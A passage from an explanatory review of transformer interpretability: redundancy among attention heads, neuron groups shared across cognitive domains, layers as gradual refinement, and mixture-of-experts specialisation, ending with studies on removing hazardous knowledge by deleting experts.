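The method has to start from a known set of primary heads, and it works less well outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues compared its rankings with direct measurements of repair in twelve cases, including inhibition heads and induction heads. The two agreed in direction in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Even in the well-studied case, when the name movers are missing, the published circuit's response differs from the whole model's by 0.30 in the score difference. Adding the eight heads that the new method ranks highest to the primary circuit reduces that circuit's mismatch from 0.47 to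 0.24, leaving part of the response unexplained.

Evidence that a head performs a function doesn't show that deleting the head will stop the model from performing it, which matters for safety. Suppose researchers find a head that supplies a dangerous piece of information in every test on the intact model. After they delete it, a head that had seemed irrelevant may supply the same information. Or the model may fail on their test prompts but succeed on others where a different head can compensate. Before claiming that the deletion removed the capability, the researchers would need to test the capability itself on varied prompts and search again for parts that have become more important.

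Deleting a larger group can help, as it did for the community of 30 heads that Richard Wang found from the weights, but researchers must still find the whole group. With gradient routing, they instead try to choose during training which weights will hold a capability.

### Neurons shared across cognitive tasks

Specialisation might be clearer in larger groups of neurons that serve a whole family of tasks. The human brain has largely distinct networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other people and reasoning about physical objects. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar division in six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The designers of these models hadn't built in any such division. (Mixture-of-experts models do contain separate blocks by design, though not necessarily for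 these subjects.)

The researchers used 46 tasks: 20 in formal reasoning, 8 in language, 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Each item pairs two nearly identical prompts with different right answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every MLP neuron they computed

$$\text{score} = (z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times g$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation on each prompt and $g$ is how strongly the model's preference between the two answers responds to a small change in that neuron. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the prompts and also affects the answer. This approximates the result of patching each neuron in turn, at a fraction of the cost. The top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model, formed each task's list.

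Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With lists of 2,000 neurons, that corresponds to about 460 shared neurons in the first case and 120 in the second. This large difference appeared in all six models, but even two tasks from the same domain did not share most of their top neurons. Neurons for different domains lie side by side in the same middle and late layers, and language neurons are also common in the early layers.

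The researchers then disrupted one task's top neurons while the model worked on a different task, by replacing the neurons' activations with those from the alternative prompt, where another answer is correct. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. Language neurons were the most selective, with drops of 20.4 points on other language tasks and less than half a point elsewhere. For social reasoning the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

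Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so shared vocabulary could explain the overlap. To check, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks automatically, once by shared neurons and once by the similarity of their prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains, grouping by neurons scored 0.78, and the best of four measures of text similarity scored 0.39. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This suggests that the finer division depends on being able to do the tasks, although GPT-2 small is also hundreds of times smaller than most of the other models, which might matter in other ways.

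When the researchers widened each list from the top 0.1% of neurons to the top 5%, the overlaps were 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Some convergence is inevitable with longer lists, but strong specialisation seems to be confined to a small number of neurons.

How the neurons are disrupted matters even more to anyone who wants to delete a capability. Values from the alternative prompt push the model towards a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also set the neurons to their average values, which only withholds information. Formal reasoning then fell by 8.0 points instead of 32.9, and physical reasoning by 1.8 instead of 14.9. So neutralising the most important neurons for one physical-reasoning task barely reduced the model's performance on the others.

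### Why such groups form

Han and colleagues suggest that the groups form because they reduce interference. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may have to work out a character's motives and the path of a bullet at once, and the two computations would disturb each other if they used the same neurons. Learning could also cause interference, because an update that improves arithmetic could damage other abilities that rely on the same neurons. In the brain, separate groups might also save energy, since fewer cells need to be active at a time. But a transformer's training doesn't penalise active neurons, so saving energy can't be the only reason for specialisation.

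Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, argue that interference can't be the origin of the groups, because part of the pattern exists before the network has learned anything. They trained a 410-million-weight Pythia model from scratch and applied the same scoring method to 14 tasks at every step. Two of the tasks test whether a noun agrees with words like "this" and "those", one with regular plurals and the other with irregular ones. In the untrained network, these two tasks already shared 15% of their top neurons, 3.6 times the study's baseline. (This 15% isn't comparable with the figures from the larger models, because Li and Li counted the top 1% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% and calculated overlap differently.) The overlap jumped around step 18 and again around step 80, when it passed 50%. It jumped at similar points in a second run.

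The early overlap is less surprising given that both tasks use nearly the same sentences, and a network with random weights will tend to process similar sentences in similar ways. Li and Li say that an untrained network has no circuits, only a statistical alignment between the inputs, the random weights and the output. Heap and colleagues' results with random transformers similarly suggest that regularities in text can look like learned structure.

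The early overlap is also between two language tasks, so it doesn't explain why language and physical reasoning would use different neurons. In this small model, the physical-reasoning tasks showed almost no grouping. At 81 of the first 85 steps, they overlapped about as much with tasks from other domains as with each other, and the model had barely begun to learn them. This fits the GPT-2 result, where tasks clearly grouped by domain only when the model could do them.

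Both explanations may therefore be partly right. Similar inputs could determine which tasks start out sharing neurons, and interference could then lead those tasks to use separate neurons as the model learns. The direct evidence for interference is mixed. In one run, the two agreement tasks pulled their shared neurons in conflicting directions while the shared group was growing, and the conflict eased after the group shrank. This pattern was much weaker in the other run.

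The study covers only two runs of one model and fewer than 170 training steps. Li and Li have published predictions for a model with 2.8 billion weights. They expect physical reasoning to form its own group once the model starts to learn it.

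## Layers as steps of gradual refinement

Researchers can delete most single layers of a trained transformer, or swap two neighbouring layers, and the model often predicts text almost as well as before. This suggests that not every layer depends heavily on the one before it, even though a diagram of a transformer looks like an assembly line in which each layer completes one job and passes on the result. Some learned circuits do depend on the order of the layers. An induction head, for instance, can use information from a previous-token head only if that head is in an earlier layer.

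The rival picture relies on each layer adding its output to the residual stream. A layer can therefore make a small correction to a running estimate, and the next layer receives nearly the same vector as it would have without the correction. But the computation graph doesn't force corrections to be small. A layer could cancel the vector it receives and replace the estimate entirely, so whether layers refine or replace the estimate depends on training.

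### Paths through a residual network

The idea of refinement comes from image recognition. In a residual network, or ResNet, a connection carries the input of each block of layers past the block and adds it to the block's output. Transformers later adopted the same addition. The designers of ResNets introduced these connections in 2015 to train much deeper networks, and they credited the good results to depth. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, offered a different explanation. If $y_0$ is the input and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are two blocks, the network computes

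$$y_1 = y_0 + f_1(y_0), \qquad y_2 = y_1 + f_2(y_1) = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

There are four paths from input to output: past both blocks, through $f_1$ only, through $f_2$ only, and through both. Suppose the input is 10, $f_1$ multiplies what it receives by 0.1, and $f_2$ multiplies by 0.2. The four paths then contribute 10, 1, 2 and 0.2, which add up to 13.2. Deleting $f_1$ leaves 10 and 2, so the output falls by only 9%. Without the bypass connections, the output would be 0.2, and deleting $f_1$ would make it ten times too large. (Real blocks are nonlinear, so we can't separate the contributions this cleanly.)

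Each additional residual block doubles the number of paths through the network, and deleting one block removes half of them. A conventional network has only one path. Veit and colleagues compared a conventional 15-layer network with a 110-layer ResNet on small photographs in ten classes. Deleting any one layer of the conventional network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting any one of the ResNet's 54 blocks made no noticeable difference, except for blocks that shrink the image, where the effect was modest. Deleting ten blocks at random raised the error rate only from about 6% to around 20%, but deleting 20 did severe damage. When the researchers instead swapped random pairs of blocks, the error rose gradually with the amount of shuffling.

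Most paths through this ResNet contain 19 to 35 blocks. But almost all of the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes each weight, comes through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Veit and colleagues then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, so that training used mainly short paths. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They concluded that a ResNet behaves like an ensemble of fairly shallow networks.

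The committee picture doesn't explain how a block can still work when the blocks before it have changed. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that neighbouring blocks all estimate the same features. One block makes a rough estimate and later ones improve it, so a block's input keeps the same meaning even if an earlier correction is missing. Let $A_i$ be the value that feature $i$ is approaching, and $a_i^k$ the estimate after block $k$. The proposal predicts that

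$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_i^k - A_i\right] = 0$$

This means an estimate may be wrong on a particular image, but on average it is neither too high nor too low. Greff and colleagues tested this on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 images. The network has four stages, each a group of blocks that work on vectors of the same size. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the estimates were too low. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence, since any series of small additions tends to get closer to its endpoint.

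On this account, a ResNet moves to a new kind of feature only between stages, where its designers change the size of the vectors. A transformer's stream has the same width throughout, so nothing in its graph marks where the kind of work changes.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

If layers refine an estimate, we should be able to read it before it is finished. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the stream after an intermediate layer $\ell$:

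$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here Norm is the model's final layer normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The result is a score for every token, as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

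Researchers keep the model's weights fixed and train the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible.

A model should continue the prompt "The Statue of Liberty is located in" with "New York City". A researcher can save the stream at "in" after each layer, apply the tuned lens, and note where "New" ranks among all the tokens in the vocabulary. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) did this for many factual prompts. When Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, gave a correct answer of three tokens, the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20, and the third at around layer 12. The later tokens might be easier because the earlier ones are already in the text. In the example, "York" is an obvious continuation once "New" is there.

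The logit lens is misleading when a layer represents information along directions different from those the output step uses, which is common in early layers. When Gupta and colleagues applied it to early layers, most of the top predictions were rare tokens. The most likely reason is that rare tokens make up most of the vocabulary, so a nearly meaningless reading will usually produce one.

The tuned lens corrects for this, but it may add information of its own. If an early vector contained no useful information, the trained correction could do no better than output each token's overall frequency, and a reader might mistake this for the model's prediction. This matters for Gupta and colleagues' main claim, that models form early predictions and refine them in later layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens for more than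 75% of Wikipedia passages, compared with about 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer.

To test whether the lens was responsible, the researchers retrained it with the influence of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still one of its most frequent early predictions. This is evidence that the lens isn't simply biased towards common tokens, although the test covered only one word. Even if the early guess is in the stream, the reading doesn't show that later layers use it.

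A patching experiment gives better evidence that the answer develops in steps. Gupta and colleagues ran Pythia-6.9B on a question with the possible answers "positive" and "negative". They saved the residual stream at the answer position after a given layer, then copied it into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with one of the four letters when the copied state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a late one. This suggests that the model can still pick up the set of options from the prompt after the early layers, but has fixed the set by the late ones. The tuned lens predicted this change well in three of the four models they studied. It failed in Llama 3 8B, where it ranked "neutral" near the top although that wasn't one of the options.

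### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions* also repeated the ResNet deletion test on transformers. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other single layer made the model's predictions almost imperceptibly worse. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a broader test on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. They deleted each layer in turn, and in a separate experiment swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting.

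The first layer was again the exception. Without it, the models' predictions spread over many tokens, close to random guessing. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer is an extension of the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors, so every later layer relies on it. Swapping the last two layers also did severe damage in Pythia, but little in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues propose that layers work in four stages. The earliest layers join pieces of words and names into units, the next ones build up features, the second half turns those features into predictions, and the last layer removes leftover information that would make the predictions less sharp. The boundaries between the stages are fuzzy, and the four stages remain a hypothesis.

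Order can also matter in a network that is robust to swaps. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 must run before the name-copying head in layer 9. Swapping layers 4 and 5 doesn't change this order. Swapping layers 8 and 9 would put the copying head before the inhibition heads in layer 8, but still after those in layer 7. Swapping neighbouring layers can therefore fail to reveal a dependence between layers that are further apart.

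Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. For each block size, they looked for the block whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as its input, deleted it, and connected the layers on either side. They then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training, which made up for the mismatch at the join. The effect depended on the task:

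| What the researchers measured | Effect of removing layers |
|---|---|
| MMLU, four-option exam questions on many subjects | Little change until a threshold, then a fall to guessing: about 45–55% of layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2, 20% in Qwen |
| MMLU with written reasoning (Llama 2 70B) | Little change over a similar range |
| GSM8K, grade-school maths, and HellaSwag, common-sense completions (Llama 2 70B) | Accuracy fell as soon as any layers were gone |
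| Prediction of ordinary text, after healing | Slow, steady worsening |

The half of Llama 2's layers that can be removed still do something. They are mostly deep layers, but they don't include the last one, which changes the residual stream a great deal. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers hold most of the knowledge needed for exam questions and that deeper layers matter more for reasoning.

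Their method assumes that a layer which barely turns the stream is unimportant. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) shows why this assumption can be wrong. Suppose a layer adds a vector one tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it. The cosine between the stream before and after is 0.995, so the layer seems unimportant. But if a later layer reads that direction and amplifies it, deleting the earlier layer can change the answer. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that deleting the layer that changes the stream least can reduce a transformer's accuracy from perfect to zero.

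Similarly, in the real language model OLMo, layer 16 changes the stream very little, but deleting it reduced accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. Across three models, the similarity measure gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, and the error was substantial in 53.6%. A layer's importance also varied with the task. Deleting OLMo's layer 14 reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths problems but by about 1% on a set of programming problems.

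The same study weakens the claim that every layer is necessary for reasoning. Hinostroza and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama 3 8B by how much accuracy fell when each was deleted, then removed the least important ones. Accuracy on HellaSwag stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers removed. Part of the immediate fall that Gromov and colleagues saw may therefore have come from removing the wrong layers.

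### Whether harder problems use more depth

A model might still save its deeper layers for hard problems. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion weights and Qwen 3 models with up to 32 billion. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of all later layers changed. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half changed these outputs a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected next-token prediction about as strongly.

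The researchers then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and looked for effects at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had hardly any effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The second half therefore seems to adjust the prediction of the current token and produce few intermediate results for later use. This fits the logit lens readings, which began to agree with the model's final top five tokens at about the middle layer.

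To compare easy and hard problems, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_\ell$ on later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

Three layers with effects of 6, 3 and 1 give a score of 1.5, while effects of 1, 3 and 6 give 2.5. The researchers used maths problems at several levels of difficulty, and questions that require a chain of facts, with 20 examples for each level or chain length. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of facts. With so few examples, they could have missed a small rise, but Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, also found that Qwen 2.5 models don't use more layers for harder problems. Models trained to write long chains of thought used no more of their depth than their base models. Their better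 reasoning seems to come from writing more tokens, each of which gets its own pass through the layers.

Larger models appear to spread similar work over more layers. Csordás and colleagues used a linear map for every pair of layers to predict the stream of a 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model from that of a 1.5-billion-weight one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model, though this was only one pair of models. Hu and colleagues found that the number of effective layers grew with model size, from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, but their share of the total stayed about the same. Extra layers are still useful. Among 132 base models, deeper ones performed better even after Csordás and colleagues allowed for differences in width.

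Gupta and colleagues describe depth use as depending on complexity, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two findings concern different things. With the tuned lens, words like "the" reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until around layer 20. However, a token can become readable early while all the remaining layers still run and adjust its probability. Also, if the lens reads "the" as the early guess on most passages, it will be right early whenever the answer is "the", even if the model has done nothing special to finish that case quickly.

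There is better evidence that the training recipe affects how models use depth. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, and these models did use deeper layers for later steps of a calculation, although the researchers checked only four examples by hand. The effect was stronger in a design that repeats the same layers. Training an existing Llama model further on the same material made little difference.

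*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that further training had a larger effect on GPT-2 and Pythia models, which were trained to work out relations from chains of varying length. Models free to specialise used more layers overall on longer chains and reached plausible answers earlier on short ones. Models whose training also preserved their general language ability used more of their early layers to combine information on longer chains, but did not reach plausible answers earlier on short ones. The fixed use of depth in Llama and Qwen is therefore not a hard constraint of the transformer design.

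### Several steps in one pass

The order of layers matters most when one step needs the result of another. To answer who was married to the singer of "Imagine", a model can identify John Lennon in one layer and look up Yoko Ono in a later one. But if it stores the facts about Lennon only in layers before the one where it identifies him, it can't go back to them within the same pass, however much the later layers refine the result.

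Having enough layers doesn't ensure that a model learns to do even two steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which compares language models trained under controlled conditions, includes a test that gives the model three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. The paper reports that transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, answered correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Most of the advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Results were similar with different wordings and answer formats.

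Some models do better on other two-step questions, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the J-space experiments. Those questions used facts the model had learned in training, so they aren't directly comparable with the birth-year test. But swapping the unspoken middle step showed that a transformer can learn to pass an intermediate result from one layer to another.

A correct answer needn't come from steps in the expected order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) decodes the entities in a chain of facts from successive layers. The stream tends to shift from earlier entities to later ones, but sometimes a later entity becomes readable first. The paper attributes this to context gathered from several tokens, which can bring up a later entity directly. In the example, "Imagine" and "married" together might suggest Yoko Ono before the model has identified Lennon. Decoding alone can't show whether the model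 reached the answer directly or step by step.

Refinement is therefore a good description of much of what the middle and later layers do in the models researchers have tested, but the same model can combine dozens of layers that adjust an existing prediction with a few lookups that must happen in order. In an 80-layer model, one two-step question might involve two lookups 30 layers apart, while another might need only a single learned association. The number of layers limits how many dependent steps can fit into one pass, but finding out how much unwritten reasoning a model actually does requires intervening on its intermediate results.

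## Mixture-of-experts models: built-in modules and what they learn

In a mixture-of-experts model, designers build separate modules into the layers. They replace a layer's MLP with several MLPs, called experts, and add a router, a small learned component that picks a few experts for each token. They do this mainly to save computation. Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion weights but uses only 13 billion for any one token (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*).

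The designers of a mixture-of-experts model usually specify only how many experts a layer has and how many of them run. What each expert does depends on training, so one expert need not handle chemistry and another law, as the name might suggest. If experts did divide the work by subject, we could remove a dangerous subject from a model by deleting its expert.

### How a router chooses experts

The router multiplies a token's vector $x$ by a learned matrix, which gives a score $s_i$ for each expert $E_i$. In Mixtral, the layer keeps the $K$ highest scores, converts them into weights that sum to one, and adds up the outputs of those experts:

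$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} g_i\, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top } K} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two for each token, and its router gives one token scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 3 have the highest scores, so they run, with weights of $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1}) = 0.73$ and 0.27. If expert 1 outputs 10 in some coordinate and expert 3 outputs −2, the layer adds $0.73 \times 10 - 0.27 \times 2$, or about 6.8, to that coordinate of the residual stream. The next token may go to experts 2 and 4. Each layer has its own router and experts, so the next layer's router chooses again for the same token.

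Experts 2 and 4 contribute nothing to the first token at this layer, and this is a hard constraint. Expert 1 handling chemistry would only be an expected use.

### Load balancing

Without load balancing, which spreads tokens more evenly across experts, a router may rarely use some of them. An expert that runs often gets more training, improves, and receives still more tokens, while the others hardly learn. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combined models that had been trained separately on subjects such as maths and code. Without load balancing, the router in some layers stopped using the code expert, even on coding problems.

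Designers therefore usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write it as

$$L_{\text{balance}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

where $n$ is the number of experts the router can choose from, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives to that expert.

This penalty can discourage experts from specialising by subject. Suppose the same four-expert layer processes a batch of one maths document and one poem of equal length. Every maths token goes to experts 1 and 2, every poem token goes to experts 3 and 4, and the router splits its probability evenly within each pair. Over the whole batch, each $f_i$ is 0.5 and each $P_i$ is 0.25, so the penalty is 2, the same as for perfectly even use. But if we calculate the penalty for the maths document alone, it is $4 \times (1 \times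 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5) = 4$. Training would then push maths tokens towards experts 3 and 4, even though all four experts were equally busy across the batch.

Many developers calculate the penalty over only a few documents at a time, because this reduces communication between processors. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) calculated it over the whole training batch and got experts with interpretable specialities, but training was 5.8% slower. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) similarly found more specialised experts in a 16-billion-weight model that balanced its load without this kind of penalty. Looser balancing didn't make prediction worse either. In smaller models, the validation loss was 2.253 with balancing over whole batches and 2.258 with balancing over each sequence. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) adds that balancing over a small group of tokens conflicts with specialisation only if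 the group lacks variety.

### What the experts learn

Jiang and colleagues looked for subject specialists in Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer and runs two of them for each token. They counted how often each expert was chosen on different parts of The Pile, a large collection of texts, at the first, middle and last layers. The distributions were very similar for physics-style papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of synthetic maths problems had a slightly different distribution. The choice of experts depended more on the form of the text than on its subject. Indentation in code, for example, always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, the first-choice expert stayed the same from one token to the next 24–28% of the time, compared with 12.5%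 by chance.

*OpenMoE* (2024) found that routing in its own model often depended on the token's identity, regardless of context. Findings from later models were less uniform. *OLMoE* (2024) measured specialisation as the share of a subject's tokens that go to a given expert. Random routing would give 12.5% for OLMoE, which runs 8 of 64 experts, and 25% for Mixtral. By this measure, OLMoE's experts were more specialised by subject than Mixtral's. One possible reason is that Mixtral's experts may have started as copies of the same ordinary MLP. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) suggests another reason, that when a model has only a few large experts, each expert has to handle a wider range of inputs.

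*RouterInterp* (2026) repeated the Mixtral analysis on a newer model. For each expert, it divided a text type's share of the expert's tokens by that type's share of the whole collection, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. Some experts had clear preferences, but the ratios varied little across a layer. The paper proposes that an expert covers a set of small, unrelated topics. If so, an expert could be quite specialised and still match poorly with any subject that a person would want to remove.

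The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to design experts that would specialise. Its design, described in *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), splits each expert into smaller ones and runs more of them. Choosing 8 experts from 64 instead of 2 from 16, for example, raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to 4,426,165,368. The design also adds shared experts, which run for every token. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), these are supposed to hold common knowledge so that the other experts needn't duplicate it.

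### A small group used for every subject

Shared experts may not keep general work away from the routed experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on exam questions grouped into nine subject areas. It listed the experts with the highest average routing weight in each area, then measured the overlap between lists as Han and colleagues did for neurons. The average overlap was 0.87 in all three models. In a model that runs eight experts, two areas that share seven score 0.78 (seven shared out of nine distinct experts), so most pairs of areas shared seven or eight.

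The researchers then looked for experts that ranked high in nearly every area and found a "standing committee" of two to five per layer. These experts received between 30% and 71% of the routing weight in the layers the researchers report in detail. The highest figure came from four experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where an even split would give them 6%. This model already has two shared experts, so training produced a second general-purpose group among the experts that were meant to specialise.

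However, the standard measurement recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions tend to end in similar ways whatever their subject, and routing often follows the form of the text, so the format may account for part of the overlap. The format might also help explain how a few experts could dominate in models whose training encourages even use. The researchers also analyzed ordinary web text, but their main evidence comes from exam questions.

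Wang, Xu and colleagues also blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% when they blocked it in an early layer, 9% in a middle layer and 3% in a late layer. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model had lost more than its knowledge of the subjects. It gave no answer in over a third of cases. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with blocking other experts, so we can't tell how much of the damage is specific to the committee.

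Researchers also disagree about whether the expert is the right unit to study. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in ordinary MLP layers, and argues that we can treat a whole expert as an interpretable module. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) instead ranks individual neurons by their importance to a subject. Removing the top 10% greatly reduced performance on that subject's tasks, while removing the same number of unimportant neurons did little harm. The sets for different subjects overlap, so removing one subject's neurons may also reduce performance on others.

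### Training experts to follow subjects

Changing the training recipe can produce a much clearer division. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained two models with the same design, each with 128 experts per layer, 8 of which run for each token. One was a standard model. In the other, EMO, all tokens in a document had to choose from a limited pool of experts during training, and different documents could use different pools. The researchers gave the model no subject labels, but a document usually stays on one subject. They balanced the load on the experts over many documents because balancing it over a few made training unstable.

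Grouping tokens by routing produced groups such as prepositions and definite articles in the standard model, and groups such as health and US politics in EMO. Keeping only the 25% of experts most relevant to each subject reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points in the standard model and about 1 point in EMO. With 12.5% of experts, the falls were about 15 and 3 points. The two complete models performed similarly, although EMO was slightly worse on some tests, such as grade-school maths (12.0% against 13.9%).

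EMO shows that a small group of experts is enough for a subject such as biology. Deleting that group might not remove the model's knowledge of biology, though, because the remaining experts may contain some of it. For safety, we would need an experiment that deletes the group and tests the remaining experts on biology.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, came closer to this test by assigning experts to datasets in advance. They started with a model trained on public web text. For each of seven further datasets, including news, code and maths, they trained one new expert alongside a frozen copy of the public one, then combined all eight experts in a single model. Only the news expert and its router settings are trained on the news data, so deleting them removes that data's direct influence. The training procedure guarantees this, so nobody has to interpret the weights.

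Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks. But the guarantee covers only the data, so the model can keep some of the ability after the expert is removed. The public model, which was not trained on the news dataset, scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full combination. Training on a related subject can also improve an ability. Further training the public model on only the maths dataset raised its score on coding problems from 1.1 to 15.8, close to the combination's 17.2. Deleting the code expert might therefore leave much of the coding ability in place.

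An expert's original subject also does not fully determine how the model will use it. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, after further training as a whole, the combined model relied mainly on the maths expert for harder maths problems, but mostly on the code expert and a general one for grade-school maths problems.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable experts

Some evidence suggests that ordinary models concentrate particular knowledge in a few experts. In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that text a developer wants a model to forget often activates a small group of experts disproportionately. But *SEUF* (2024) found that training a model to forget can make the router send the relevant tokens to other experts. The model then appears to have forgotten, but the original experts may still hold the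 knowledge. Routing can change even if the router's weights are frozen, because changes in one layer alter the input to the next layer's router.

Evidence about refusal is similarly mixed. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that safety training best balanced safety and general performance when it focused on roughly 10–15% of the experts in each layer. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* found few apparent safety experts in Mixtral. In the two other models it examined, safety seemed less concentrated in particular experts when the paper counted every expert that ran rather than only the top one.

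Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested removable experts most directly, in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They added eight new experts to every expert layer of three existing models. During further training, hazardous text could update only the new experts and general text only the original ones, a method related to gradient routing. They then deleted the new experts and, in a separate cleanup step, altered the remaining weights to disrupt how the model represents hazardous text. To measure how much hazardous biological knowledge remained, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that serves as a proxy for such knowledge and on which guessing scores 25%.

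| WMDP-Bio accuracy (%) | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Cleanup of the original model, nothing deleted | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Cleaned model fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Cleaned model fine-tuned after deletion | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |

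Deleting the experts left most of the knowledge in place, and cleanup alone removed more of it. The new experts did hold relevant knowledge, though. In Intern-S2, deleting the same number of original experts at random lowered the score only from 79.4% to 78.9%. When the researchers put the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. The new experts were enough to restore the knowledge, but the model had also stored it elsewhere. The combined procedure also lowered Qwen3.5's score on general exam questions from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, biology and health subjects accounted for more than half of the loss on these general questions.

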